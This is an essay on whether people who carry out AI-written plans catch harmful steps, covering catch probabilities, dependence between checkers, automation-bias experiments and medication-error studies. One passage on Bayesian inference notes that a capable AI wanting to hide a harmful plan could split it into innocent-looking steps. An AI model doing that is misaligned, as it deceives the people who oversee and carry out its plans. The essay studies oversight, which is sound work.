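# People who carry out AI-written plans: when they catch harmful steps and when they only implement them

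## What someone carrying out a plan can and cannot catch

An AI system can write a plan that it has no means of carrying out, such as a laboratory protocol, a café's weekly orders or a list of errands. People then do the pipetting, the buying and the driving. Many of those who build, regulate and study such systems count these people as a safeguard because they expect anyone given a harmful instruction to notice the harm and refuse. This sometimes happens, but it depends on what the person can see, what they know and how free they are to stop, as it did with written instructions long before computers wrote any.

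The Swedish food magazine Matmagasinet printed an apple cake recipe that called for 20 nutmegs instead of two pinches. Anyone who has baked with nutmeg would notice the error. According to The Local's *Swedish magazine's recipe mistake poisons four* (2008), the magazine at first only wrote to its 50,000 subscribers and put a leaflet in the shop copies, because the staff did not think anyone would bake something so bitter or find that much nutmeg. It recalled the shop copies after four adults ate one such cake and became dizzy and had headaches. Nobody counted the bakers who noticed the error and used a pinch instead.

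A driver in Burlington, Vermont, had less information to warn him. He and two friends were following Waze, Google's navigation app, in a borrowed Jeep in rain and fog. He followed the app's direction to go straight and drove down a boat ramp onto the ice of Lake Champlain, according to the police account in The Times of Israel's *Waze navigation app sends US driver into lake*. Fox News reported that the Jeep sank before the three understood what was happening, though they all escaped unharmed. Going straight is usually safe, and the fog hid the danger ahead. A slower or warier driver might still have spotted the ramp, so it is unclear how much the fog contributed to the accident and how much the driver's trust in the app did.

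### Executors, actuators and overseers

An executor is a person who carries out steps of a plan that someone or something else wrote, as the baker and the driver both did. Engineers use the word actuator for a part that turns a command into physical action without judging it, such as the motor that closes a valve. For safety purposes, an executor who adds no check is also an actuator. An overseer is a person who can notice that a plan is going wrong and can stop or change it. The same person may be an overseer for one step and only an actuator for the next, so a job title is a poor guide to which role someone has.

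Some plans come from an AI agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal using tools such as email, payments or a browser. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds to its definition that an agent works with little or no human oversight. The person the agent needs to carry out its plan therefore seems even more valuable as a check.

The case for counting execution as a safeguard rests largely on timing. A person can still review a system's output and step in before it takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) identifies this as the period when oversight can matter most. Someone carrying out a plan is always involved at that point, because nothing happens until they act. They may also have things the planner lacks, such as a view of the room, years of experience in the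 trade, a conscience and a fear of prosecution. Safety engineers often use several independent safeguards so that one can fail without disaster, a strategy called defence-in-depth, and a person who has to carry out the plan anyway seems to provide one of these safeguards without extra work.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to set up oversight deliberately, by assigning it to someone, training them and giving them a place in its structure. They distinguish the people who do a task with an AI system from the people who oversee that task. One person can fill both roles, but hiring someone to do the task does not also make them its overseer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) also exclude people who only observe and people whose choices are "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that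 does not work. A check that exists mainly on paper can do damage, because it may lead organisations to test a system less thoroughly. The EDPS warns that this can happen when they assume that people will catch the system's errors.

### Three conditions for a catch

Three things have to happen before an executor catches a harmful step. The harm has to show in what the executor sees, the executor has to recognise it, and the executor then has to stop. As a formula:

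P(catch) = P(harm shows) × P(executor recognises it, given that it shows) × P(executor stops, given that they recognise it)

Because each later factor assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the multiplication is exact and does not require the three to be unrelated.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the harm is visible in half of cases, executors recognise 60% of the visible harms, and they stop for 70% of the harms they recognise. They would then stop 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 21%, of harmful steps. This is an interception rate, the share of errors that someone catches before they take effect. The other 79% would go ahead, although none of the three rates seems very low on its own.

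The product can never exceed its smallest factor, which matters when deciding where to spend money. Training these executors to recognise every harm they see would raise the rate only to 0.35, because they would still never see half the harms. Making them completely free and willing to stop would raise it to 0.30, while showing them everything would raise it to 0.42. If any factor is zero, the executor catches no harms and only implements the plan, however high the other two are.

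Gaube and colleagues list what overseers need in order to notice a problem, and their list applies well to people carrying out plans. Relevant cues may be out of sight, arrive late or be scattered across several systems. Even when a cue reaches someone, they have to notice and interpret it, and their experience, their prior beliefs and how bad they expect a mistake to be all affect how they interpret it.

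Stopping probably has the most ways to go wrong of the three factors, though it looks like the simplest. Sterz and colleagues name four requirements for an effective overseer: power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions and attention, and intentions that fit the role. Knowledge covers the first two factors of the formula, and the other three requirements bear on stopping. The EDPS describes two cases in which formal authority to override a system had little effect. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016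 to 2019, staff in theory had both the power and the understanding to override a wrong notice. But their targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many went out without proper review.

### When several people carry out the plan

If one executor catches 21% of harmful steps, more executors should catch more. If three people each look at the same step and their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss a harmful one is 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79, or about 0.49, so together they catch about 51%. Under the same assumption, ten people would catch about 91%.

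That calculation assumes the failures are independent. Nuclear engineers have long had a rough method for cases where they are not, called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). Let k be the chance that a second person fails independently of the first. Once the first person has failed, THERP raises that chance to a + (1 − a)k, where a is the degree of dependence: 0 for none, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. For two people checking one step, it gives the following chances that both miss a harm.

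| Dependence | Each alone misses 79 in 100 | Each alone misses 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 0.01% |
| Low | 63.2% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | 64.8% | 0.15% |
| High | 70.7% | 0.51% |
| Complete | 79.0% | 1.00% |

Dependence between two checkers raises their joint miss rate most sharply when both are good at catching harms. If each misses one harm in a hundred and their errors are independent, both will miss the same harm one time in ten thousand. High dependence makes that about fifty times more likely. The exact dependence values are poorly supported, however. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the THERP handbook gave no documented basis for them and asked for revisions as data came in, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park's own first estimates, from students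 running a simulated reactor, range from about 20% to 100% dependence. Those estimates are for successive actions by the same student, with at most 16 trials per pair of actions, so they provide little evidence about dependence between two people.

According to *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), a shared misunderstanding of the situation links people's failures. A different crew or a long gap in time does not guarantee a fresh look, because a whole organisation can share the misunderstanding, but new information can correct it. In the paper's example of a reactor losing coolant, operators may disbelieve instruments that show the level falling, but once the pumps falter and alarms go off, that earlier mistake no longer makes the next one more likely.

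People who work from the same plan share its wording and its gaps. In the illustrative example, if the harm shows either to everyone or to no one, the 0.5 applies once to the whole group. If the people are otherwise independent, three executors then catch 40% of harmful steps, instead of the 51% they would catch if the harm showed or not independently for each person. Ten catch just under 50%, and even a thousand could not catch more than 50%. Adding one executor who sees something the others do not, such as the stockroom or the patient, may help more than adding many who see only the same plan.

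### Harm in a step and harm in a plan

A step-level harm is one that a competent person can recognise from a single step and its immediate setting, such as an instruction to put twenty nutmegs in a cake. A plan-level harm arises from how steps combine, so no single step reveals it. Suppose one shop assistant is told to leave the loading door unlocked for a late delivery, another to switch off the alarm for maintenance, and a third to move the day's takings to the back office. Shops have ordinary reasons to do each of these things, but doing all three on the same evening makes a burglary easy.

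A plan can be harmful without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues describe systems-theoretic process analysis as an engineering method that examines how parts, people and conditions interact to cause accidents, rather than only how single components fail. An AI agent that schedules the alarm work and the late delivery for the same evening might simply have failed to consider how the two interact. The assistants are no better placed to notice the problem when the harm is unintended.

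Task fragmentation divides work so that each person sees only a piece of it, and a problem that one person doing all the work would have seen is then visible to no one. Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, argues that it also affects people's willingness to object. Subdivided tasks seem harmless, and people's attention moves from the meaning of the work to the details of their own job. In most organisations superiors make plans, intermediaries pass them on and others carry them out, and the further someone is from the result, the less the sight of harm restrains them. Bandura adds that someone can feel a strong duty to a superior but no responsibility for the effects of the work, which makes them a good subordinate but a poor safeguard against harm. He is writing about cruelty, often on a large scale, so his argument applies only partly to a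 misjudged café order, though fragmentation would hide the problem in both cases.

### Inferring the plan from one step

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, suggests that even a sharp person carrying out a plan has a fairly poor chance of recognizing that it is harmful from one innocent-looking step. *Bayes at the Bedside*, a paper on markers for multiple sclerosis, sets out the form of the rule that doctors use for test results, in which the odds after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio. For a step in a plan, the likelihood ratio is how often the step appears in harmful plans divided by how often it appears in harmless ones.

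In the example of the assistant and the loading door, suppose that one plan in 100 is harmful, so the odds of harm are 1 to 99, and that an instruction to leave the door unlocked appears in 30% of harmful plans and 30% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.30 = 1, so after the assistant reads the instruction, the odds are still 1 to 99 and the chance that the plan is harmful is still 1%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is uninformative, a point that *Mutual Information as a Performance Measure for Binary Predictors* treats as well known. Being clever, honest and alert will not help the assistant, because the instruction gives no evidence of harm. If the step were more common in harmless plans, reading it should make the assistant slightly less suspicious. An author who wanted to hide a harmful plan would choose such steps, which is one reason the argument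 matters for plans from very capable AI.

Now suppose the assistant also hears from a colleague that the alarm will be off that same evening. If the two instructions occur together in 15% of harmful plans and only 0.1% of harmless ones, the combination is 150 times as common in harmful plans. The odds of harm become 150 to 99, so the chance of harm rises from 1% to about 60%, even though the door instruction is the same.

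Knowing the purpose of an instruction can also help if the assistant can check it. Suppose the door is supposed to be open for a delivery, but the assistant looks in the order book and finds none due. If that would happen with 80% of harmful plans containing the door instruction and 5% of harmless ones, it is 16 times as likely with a harmful plan, and the chance of harm rises to about 14%. That is far from proof, but it is more than enough reason to make a phone call. A purpose that nobody can check helps much less, because a harmful plan can include a respectable reason.

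The chance that a suspicious plan is harmful also depends on how common harmful plans are. If only one plan in 10,000 is harmful, the same suspicious pair of door and alarm puts the chance of harm at about 1.5%. An assistant who stopped work every time they saw that pair would be wrong more than 98 times in 100, and the manager would soon object.

### Trusting the plan too much or too little

That kind of experience makes people more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it fails to flag. Researchers have measured it in pilots, among others. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely when the system is reliable, because people then have good reason to put their attention elsewhere. After a long run without bad consequences, the habit may develop into what psychologists call learned carelessness.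 In terms of the formula, the harm is still visible, but the executor has stopped looking for it.

The bias produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated instruction, such as when a driver sees the water but keeps going because the app's route goes that way. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not report it, such as when a café worker serves milk from a warm fridge because the fault list on the screen was empty. Someone who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect let the machine decide. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for cases in which a person formally makes the final decision but a system's recommendation steers it.

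Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an automated system's advice even when it is right. It can look like vigilance, because someone who refuses every instruction stops every harmful step. But that person also blocks every good step, so a count of harms caught means little without a count of good steps blocked.

What an executor could see, what they knew and whether they could stop correspond to the three factors of the formula. What they caught has to come from the record, and the record is often thin, since a step that someone quietly declined to take seldom leaves a trace. For a flight crew, a hospital ward, a wartime factory or a stranger whom an AI agent has hired for an afternoon, the questions are the same:

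- What could the executors see?
- What did they know?
- Could they stop?
- What did they in fact catch?

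## Pilots and an electronic checklist that named the wrong engine

Airline pilots have long training, instruments that show the state of the aircraft, and direct control of it to help them catch a bad instruction. Yet in a flight-simulator experiment reported in *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), 75% of the pilots who used an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional one. One engine was on fire, and the automated checklist advised shutting down the other, although cockpit indicators contradicted it. On a two-engine aircraft, that mistake leaves the crew depending on the burning engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives these figures, which are the experiment's best-known results.

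A cockpit checklist is a short plan. Its author decides in advance what to do when an engine fails, and the crew carries out the items in order. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes two electronic versions that NASA installed in a simulator. One required the crew to confirm each item after completing it. The other sensed which items were complete and marked them off automatically. Twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine trip of four short flights, using either one of these versions or a paper checklist.

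The two papers share two authors and compare the same kinds of checklist, so they probably describe the same simulation. If so, the percentages come from very few people. Twelve crews divided evenly among three checklists would make four crews for each, so 75% and 25% would mean three crews and one. Suppose that four of the eight crews in those two groups would have shut down the wrong engine whichever checklist they had. Random assignment would still put at least three of the four in the automated group about 24% of the time (in 17 of the 70 possible ways of dividing the crews). The experiment gives good reason to suspect that automated checklists encourage this mistake, but it is too small to estimate reliably how often they do.

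Mosier, Palmer and Degani also compared crews who worked from a checklist with crews who performed the steps from memory. They concluded that making the procedure more automatic in either way discourages crews from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors. Since a pilot working from memory has no computer to defer to, part of the problem seems to come from having the next step ready before looking at the engine.

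### What pilots remembered afterwards

In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, which show most of their information on computer screens. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automated systems sometimes gave wrong information or failed to report a problem. In one event, a message falsely reported an engine fire. Mosier (2009) recounts in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that pilots who shut down the engine later justified the decision by recalling several other indicators of a fire, none of which had been present.

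Mosier calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can contribute to it, because pilots who know which signs go with an engine fire may see the signs they expect. Phantom memory also makes checking hard to measure. People who followed a bad instruction may sincerely report that they confirmed it first, so an employer who asks staff afterwards whether they checked will probably overestimate how often they did. A record of which displays they opened would be better evidence.

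Jovchevski and colleagues cite a finding from the 1998 study that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Experience should help people recognise a problem when they see it, but it may also make them less inclined to check for one.

### Students with an automated assistant

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from an experiment with 80 undergraduates, described in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA. The students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told those students that the aid could be wrong or miss events but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100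 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were.

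The aid still improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They did better on the ordinary events but much worse on the few where the aid had failed and only they could catch the problem.

A second experiment tested whether having a partner reduced errors. Skitka's team put 144 students into 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. Across all the crews, students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time. But the pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind than students working alone. The second student was supposed to help watch the instruments but also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. That extra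 work may explain some of the result, though real co-pilots also have other work to do.

### Why people follow a wrong instruction

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attributed both omission and commission errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On this account, people rely on an instruction instead of finding out what is happening, so they stop looking before they reach the evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues call this weak automation bias, and they call it strong automation bias when someone knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway.

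Skitka tried to tell these apart with a written scenario modelled on the 1992 experiment. Seventy students read that an aircraft's computer was reporting a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and in the distance to the nearest airport. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, almost exactly neutral. When one source was more reliable, most students followed that source.

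The average bias therefore disappeared when the students did not have to look for the contrary evidence. This supports the idea that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they fail to check. Some students still leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, and those who scored as more closed-minded leaned slightly more towards the computer. The students also had nothing to do but compare the two sources in a written question, whereas pilots have to fly the plane at the same time.

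Busy people may have no attention left for checking. Mosier describes a later study in which pilots who met conflicting indicators took longer and checked more. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. But divided attention cannot explain every case of automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias even when people had only one task, such as interpreting a computer-read heart trace. In Skitka's first experiment, the students with the aid did not do significantly better at the joystick task, so there is little sign that they stopped watching the gauges to concentrate on the target.

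People may also treat the machine as an authority. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (correlation 0.66), as did those who believed that it made them more accurate (0.59). Skitka asked about these beliefs after the task, so some students may have formed them afterwards to explain their own behaviour.

A case from the 2003 Iraq War looks more like strong automation bias. The US Army's Patriot missile system mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators acted on the system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. More evidence might not have helped, because they already had reason to doubt the system. They would have needed to feel entitled to act on that doubt.

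### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To make the groups similar, the study included only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They gave an answer, received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

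The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2022 | 2025 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a predicted share of rounds in which the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
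| Did not change their answer to follow right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% figures understate how often wrong advice succeeded, because the totals seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. About 45% of the public's rounds came with AI advice, which would be about 1,580 of their 3,510 easier rounds, close to the total of 1,592 that Kahn and colleagues used. The predicted rates of 18.2% and 8.3% are more useful for judging how people respond to a bad instruction.

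The 45% in the last row is weak evidence of aversion to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and call the rejections algorithm aversion. But the study counted advice as followed only when someone changed their answer, and the totals are too large to cover only the rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, saw that the algorithm agreed and kept the same answer therefore seems to count as having rejected good advice. If the advice was right in about half the rounds, the figures would mean that people rejected right advice about 90% of the time, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

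Rejecting a correct system can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

The difference between the cadets and the public in following wrong advice is better supported. It remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, trust in AI, background in AI, age and sex. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The public changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds.

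West Point's training may explain this, but the comparison cannot prove it. The academy selects its students, and the cadets took the survey three years later, after AI tools had become much more familiar. The public also scored 52% in practice on a two-choice question, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

### Experts and their own work

Members of the public performed close to chance, which raises the question of whether people who know a job well would do better. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and others in which wrong recommendations from a computer made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms. Accuracy fell at every level of experience, although less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the computer.

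Other studies have found little or no automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed research on AI systems that help people analyse data. They found conflicting results on whether experts in the subject show the bias, even among studies of systems that suggest a single answer to accept or reject. They suspect that many of the contradictions in this research arise because researchers describe their tasks poorly, strip away the context or test people who would never use the system.

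Ziadeh and Knoche also report that experts rely less on a system's explanation of a recommendation because they can often decide from the raw data, as a doctor can from a patient's record. This is a reason to expect less bias when experts do their real work with the data in front of them, but it is a weaker reason when they receive only an instruction.

Bias also tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only helping with the analysis, according to a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite. A plan consists almost entirely of specific actions, so people carrying one out may be more prone to the bias than people reading an AI system's assessment of the same situation.

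### What training, effort and accountability change

Skitka's second experiment also compared three kinds of training. The researchers told one group of students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must. They taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and also told them to check every instruction. Out of six wrong instructions, the three groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no significant difference.

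Teaching people about the bias helped more than ordering them to check. Students with the best training still followed 43% of the wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. The training probably made them more suspicious of the instructions they received, but it gave them no cue to look for events the aid did not announce.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had more favourable attitudes to AI. In many workplaces, carrying out an instruction takes one click, while refusing it means filling in a form, writing an explanation and waiting for a supervisor.

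Jovchevski and colleagues propose making it take more effort to accept a system's recommendation, using tools that prompt people to reflect first, including some that present reasons to doubt it. It is uncertain whether such tools work over months, since people can learn to click past a question just as the students ignored the word "Verify".

Holding some of the pilots accountable in the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported the same link between feeling accountable and checking in both students and commercial pilots, although these may be the same pilots as in the 1998 study.

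The link between feeling accountable and checking does not show that the feeling causes people to check, because careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible. An employer can make staff contractually responsible for the results of an AI system's plan, but the pilot study gives little reason to think that the contract alone would make them check the plan.

### From one instruction to a long plan

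All these experiments gave people a fair chance to catch the error. Jovchevski and colleagues count following a wrong instruction as automation bias only if evidence against it was available. In the formula for catching a harmful step, the experimenters in effect set the chance that the harm shows to 1, so their results measure only whether people then recognise it and stop. Someone carrying out part of a long plan may have no evidence of where the plan is going.

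Small error rates also add up. If a plan contains ten wrong instructions and a person's chance of following each one is independent of the others, the 18.2% rate predicted for the public gives about an 87% chance of following at least one. At the cadets' 8.3% rate, the chance is still about 58%. These figures are only illustrative, because the errors in a real plan would not be independent. A person who catches the first error may distrust the rest of the plan, and a person who misses it may take the lack of an immediate disaster as a sign that the plan is sound.

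The experiments cannot show which of these is more common. Skitka's students worked for little more than an hour, and the aid failed in 12 of their 100 events. An AI system that plans a shop's orders might go months without a serious mistake, so staff would have much longer to develop learned carelessness. Kahn and colleagues cite evidence that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

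People carrying out a longer plan also have more ways to check it than pilots facing an engine fire. Someone with a week to carry out an order can telephone the supplier, ask a colleague or wait to see how the first step turns out. Participants in a simulator could do none of this, so their results may underestimate how often people catch harmful steps in slow work where they are free to ask questions. People probably catch fewer harmful steps than these results suggest when every instruction in a plan is reasonable by itself, because none of the experiments included such a plan.

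## Nurses and pharmacists carrying out doctors' orders

A medication order is a short written plan in which a doctor sets the drug, dose and schedule. A pharmacist reviews the order and supplies the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient. A nurse who doubts an order can usually look up the drug, ask a colleague, examine the patient or phone the doctor before acting on it. Hospitals expect nurses to do this, and both nurses and pharmacists have a professional duty to question an order that looks wrong. Researchers have tested how nurses respond to bad orders and counted how many bad orders hospital staff catch.

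### Two experiments with a telephoned overdose

In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment on nurses working ordinary hospital shifts. A stranger telephoned the ward, said he was a doctor, and asked the nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug labelled Astroten. He promised to sign the order when he arrived. The researchers had invented the drug, and the capsules were harmless. But the label listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules did not allow nurses to take such orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses prepared to give the dose before an observer stopped them.

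The researchers also asked 33 other nurses and nursing students what they would do in the same situation, and 31 said they would refuse. The science-education publisher JoVE presents this contrast between written answers and real behaviour as the point of the study. The contrast is a good reason to distrust surveys in which staff say they would question a dangerous instruction.

About half of the nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. All 22 nurses could have seen the danger by reading the label. If 11 of the 21 who complied noticed the overdose, and so did the one who refused, then 12 of the 22 noticed it (55%) and only 1 of those 12 refused (8%). At that rate, only about two of the 22 would have refused even if every nurse had read the label carefully. Some of the nurses who noticed may have assumed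 that the doctor had a reason for exceeding the limit, and so not recognised the harm. The nurses also reported only afterwards what they had noticed, and their memories may have been unreliable.

Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment but used Valium, a sedative that nurses knew well, and let the nurses talk to one another. Only 2 of 18 obeyed, according to *Hofling et al. (1966)* on the student revision site Get Revising. With so few nurses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 35%, but even 35% is far below the 95% in Hofling's experiment.

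According to Simply Psychology, Rank and Jacobson thought that knowing the effects of an overdose made it easier for nurses to justify defying a doctor. A nurse who can name the harm can give the doctor a reason for refusing. If they were right, knowledge helps people stop as well as recognise a problem. JoVE gives more weight to the chance to discuss the order with colleagues. Rank and Jacobson changed the drug and the working conditions together, so their result cannot separate these explanations. Nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors between 1966 and 1977.

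If familiarity with the drug made the difference, an experienced person working alone could be a good check on a plan in their own field. If it was talking to colleagues, the same person might comply when alone and refuse when someone else is in the room.

JoVE also describes a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass, who found that nurses who had refused a doctor's order felt more personally responsible for the outcome. As with the pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation, it is unclear whether the feeling caused the behaviour.

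### How many errors staff caught at each stage

An experiment with one telephone call cannot show how often nurses catch doctors' real mistakes. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) followed patients on 11 units of two Boston hospitals for six months in 1993. Nurse investigators visited every unit at least daily to ask staff about errors and read patients' records. Colleagues from the same profession then interviewed the people involved, promising that their answers would not lead to discipline. The study counted only errors that had injured a patient or could have, and found 334.

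| Stage at which the error occurred | Errors | Caught before harm | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor ordering the drug | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Staff copying and verifying the order | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Pharmacy dispensing the drug | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Nurse giving the drug | 126 | 2 | 2% |
| All stages | 334 | 91 | 27% |

Nurses made 86% of the catches. They stopped 55 of the doctors' 130 ordering errors, while pharmacists stopped 8. Pharmacists know a lot about drugs, but those in these hospitals sometimes lacked the laboratory results or other patient details that would have exposed a bad order. Nurses had less training in pharmacology but could see the patient.

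Wrong doses were easier to catch than other ordering errors. Staff caught 35 of the 50 wrong doses that doctors ordered (70%) and 28 of the other 80 ordering errors (35%). Anyone who knows a drug can recognise many wrong doses from the order itself. But one doctor ordered potassium without knowing that the patient's kidneys had failed, and that order could have looked normal to anyone else who didn't know.

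Almost nobody was left to catch errors at the last step. When a doctor orders the wrong dose, the pharmacist and the nurse each have a chance to notice, but when a nurse sets an infusion pump incorrectly, the drug is already entering the patient. Leape and colleagues report that nurses in the study worked alone most of the time, which sometimes kept them from seeking help. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes a nurse who took 32 vials of the epilepsy drug phenytoin from three dispensing machines without asking anyone to check. The patient received ten times the intended dose and died. The site's commentary recommends programming the machines to limit how many vials a nurse can take, which would have forced a pause before the last step.

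The 2% figure partly reflects how the researchers counted. If a doctor ordered an overdose, the pharmacy supplied it and the nurse gave it, they recorded an error at all three stages, because each person could have prevented it. Some of the nurses' 126 errors were therefore failures to catch someone else's mistake. But only 55 of the 264 incidents involved errors at more than one stage. Even if all 55 included an error by the nurse, leaving them out gives 71 nurse errors, of which staff caught at most 2, or less than 3%.

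A larger uncertainty affects the 48%. The study would have missed any error that nobody noticed and that left no sign in the patient's record, which would make staff look better at catching errors than they were. On the other hand, a nurse who corrected an order by telephoning the doctor might not have told the investigators. It is hard to know which omission was more common.

Nurses and pharmacists also had trouble acting on their doubts. They sometimes could not find out which doctor had written an order, and when a doctor rebuffed their questions, many did not know the procedure for resolving the dispute or did not think it worked. Leape and colleagues attributed 98 errors to gaps in knowledge about drugs, 17 to poor communication between departments, and only 4 to the handling of such disputes, which suggests that lack of knowledge was a bigger problem than lack of freedom to object.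 The comparison probably understates deference, though, because no dispute arises when a nurse keeps a doubt to herself.

Staff in Boston stopped 70% of the doctors' dosing errors that the study counted, while Hofling's nurses stopped about 5%. The Boston nurses usually worked with real drugs and doctors they could call back, so their situation was closer to that in Rank and Jacobson's experiment. These conditions may explain much of the gap, but the studies counted such different things that the two percentages can't be treated as measures of the same ability.

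### How one tablet became 38½

Leape and colleagues expected better information systems to reduce errors and suggested that computers should check doses. By 2013, the medical centre of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had such a system. That July, its staff gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of one. He had come for a routine colonoscopy and was due to take the drug that evening, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Robert Wachter, the head of hospital medicine at UCSF, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

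The mistake began with a unit. The computer let doctors order a drug either as a total number of milligrams or as milligrams for each kilogram of body weight. By Wachter's account, the doctor first ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram, which came to about 193 milligrams for this patient. A tablet contained 160 milligrams. Because the difference was more than 5%, hospital policy required the pharmacist to ask the doctor to enter the order again as 160 milligrams. The doctor typed 160, but the unit was still milligrams per kilogram. The boy weighed about 38.5 kilograms, so the computer calculated:

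160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg

6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The two 160s cancel out, so the doctor, who had meant to order one tablet, ordered one for every kilogram of the boy's weight.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) describes a talk in which Wachter explained that, on paper, the doctor would have written the number of tablets. To make the same mistake, the doctor would have had to write "38½ tablets." The computer did the multiplication, so the doctor could approve the overdose while looking at a familiar number.

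#### The alerts and the pharmacist

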